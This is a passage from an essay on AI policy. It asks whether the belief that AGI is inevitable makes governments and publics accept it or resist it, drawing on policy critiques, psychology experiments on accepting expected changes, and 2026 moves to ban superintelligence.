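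That is an odd use of "fixed", since a doctor who says an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the work, and DAIR says that people can refuse to build harmful systems, so both must think people have a choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in government policy, including the European Union's AI Act, because it assumes that officials can sort AI systems by risk in advance. But the Act is one of the most extensive attempts to regulate AI, so if it counts as deterministic, that kind of determinism doesn't stop governments from regulating.

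Oldenburg and Papyshev's study covers the wording of these ideas but not their influence. They acknowledge that they don't explain how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that other researchers interview the people involved.

The AI Now Institute argues most directly that the belief encourages inaction. It says that because the race to AGI seems to have its own momentum, governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect millions of people. It adds that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as the industry's "chief enabler" through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate. The institute supports these claims with news reports, policies and officials' statements, but doesn't test whether belief in AGI caused the policies.

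Its best historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Reagan administration programme from the 1980s. Fear that Japan would dominate AI helped the programme win a billion dollars of public money, but the programme failed even by its own standards. This is fairly good evidence that fear of a rival can attract government money, but not that the money will produce the technology.

The inevitability of AGI is also a poor excuse for not regulating current AI. Even if someone is certain to build AGI in 2035, governments can still regulate facial recognition or hiring software today. An official who cites AGI as a reason not to has probably either confused whether AGI will be built with whether to regulate existing software, or didn't want to regulate in the first place.

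### Do people accept what they think is certain?

Psychologists have tested whether people come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Democrats and Republicans both thought better of a victory by the other side when it seemed more likely, and less of a victory by their own side when it seemed less likely. People who supported neither party did not show this pattern. In a second study, with 203 students, the researchers varied how likely a change in tuition fees seemed, and found the same effect for large changes but not for small ones. The effect appeared only when people had a stake in the outcome, and most people would have a stake in AGI.

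Kristin Laurin (2018) looked at what happens when an expected change actually arrives. In three field studies she compared people's attitudes just before and just after:

- San Franciscans thought better of a ban on plastic water bottles once it had come into force.
- Smokers in Ontario seemed to revise their memories after a ban on smoking in places such as restaurant patios. Just before the ban, they said they had done about 15% of their smoking in those places. Just afterwards, they put it at about 8%.
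- More than 600 Americans answered questions about Donald Trump around his inauguration in January 2017, and their views of him were more favourable a few days after it than before.

People had known for weeks that Trump would take office, but their attitudes still shifted when he did. This suggests that much of the acceptance comes only once the change is real. If so, people who oppose AGI might keep opposing it while it is only a forecast, even a confident one, and accept it after it arrives.

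An earlier experiment by Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) is even more relevant, because it compared a certain outcome with a nearly certain one. Participants read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Relative to a comparison group, those who read that the new limits were definitely coming viewed them more favourably, while those who read that there was a small chance they wouldn't come viewed them less favourably. If the same is true of AGI, calling it certain might make people resigned to it, while calling it 95% likely might make them angry.

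None of these experiments was about AI, and most concerned events with a known date. People can also come to like something and still want the government to regulate it, just as many drivers like cars and support speed limits.

Opinion polls on AI often measure what people want without asking what they think is possible. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The survey doesn't show whether people who think superhuman AI is inevitable are less likely to support such restrictions.

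Even a poll that asked both questions would leave the cause unclear, because people who want a ban may persuade themselves that a ban would work. An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could tell one random group that AGI is certain, tell another that it is coming unless governments act, and tell a third nothing. They could then ask everyone about regulation and see who was willing to sign a petition. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%.

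### "Coming unless stopped" and "cannot be stopped"

How a forecast affects someone's willingness to act should depend less on how likely AGI seems than on how much difference acting would make. Suppose three officials all want to prevent AGI but hold different beliefs about the next 20 years. The chances in the table are invented.

| What the official believes | Chance of AGI if the government does nothing | Chance if it acts | What acting achieves |
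|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is probably a long way off | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| AGI is coming unless governments stop it | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| AGI is coming and nobody can stop it | 90% | 90% | Nothing |

The last two officials make the same forecast, but one has ten times as much reason to act as the sceptic, while the other has no reason to act except to influence how AGI is built and used. Someone who wants governments to intervene could therefore do harm by persuading them that AGI is far away.

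American politics in 2026 has many examples of the belief in the middle row. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new cabinet-level agency. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's announcement that superintelligence was arriving by demanding an urgent pause and a ban. Protesters in London had held a March Against AI Extinction the day before.

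Ansari and Sanders are on the left, but Kahn reports that much of Trump's movement also favours regulating AI. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that opposition to data centres has grown enough that the industry's allies have begun to blame China for it.

Fear of powerful AI had already influenced policy before 2026. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are critical of the whole debate about AI and existential risk, and their review of 81 academic papers on the subject gives several examples. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a public warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who shares that worry, became chair of a group drafting the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The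 Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction warning, helped draft SB 1047. These examples come from the review's introduction, not its analysis of the papers, but they are about appointments and legislation, so they are closer to evidence of influence than a comparison of manifestos is.

The results so far are modest. After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a weaker law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills never become law. The forecast that AGI is near has clearly provoked opposition, but that opposition hasn't yet produced a law that would prevent AGI, so for now the forecast is at most partly self-defeating.

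### Do warnings of catastrophe make AGI seem inevitable?

Some critics think the people who warn about AGI have strengthened the belief that it is coming. According to the AI Now Institute, their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Marcus complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI have been badly wrong and also influential, "and not in a good way". Altman gave the critics some support in February 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the earliest to warn about superintelligence, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He was teasing an opponent, but he also credited Yudkowsky with getting many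 people in the field interested in AGI.

Critics often combine this with a separate complaint that the warnings distract governments from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that presenting AGI or superintelligence "as destiny" puts it ahead of democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. O'Sullivan objects that governments are setting up taskforces for hypothetical systems while labour protections fall out of date. These may be good reasons to want different priorities, but if the warnings have produced taskforces and draft laws, they haven't persuaded governments that intervening is useless. Both complaints can be right only if the warnings encourage some kinds of regulation and discourage others.

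The people who issue the warnings reply that they have never said AGI is unavoidable. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They chose "if" because they want governments to make sure nobody builds it. They could add that people won't support a ban on something they have never heard of, and that companies were already promising AGI to investors. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk and that it is far too early to give up on international policy.

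The reply is right about what the warnings say, but listeners may accept only part of them. Someone who believes that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, but doubts that governments would ever agree to stop, may decide to build it first. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, and so did the American officials who tried to keep China from getting AGI first. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch" for superintelligence research. MIRI has to persuade people both that the danger is real and that the American and Chinese governments could agree to build the switch.
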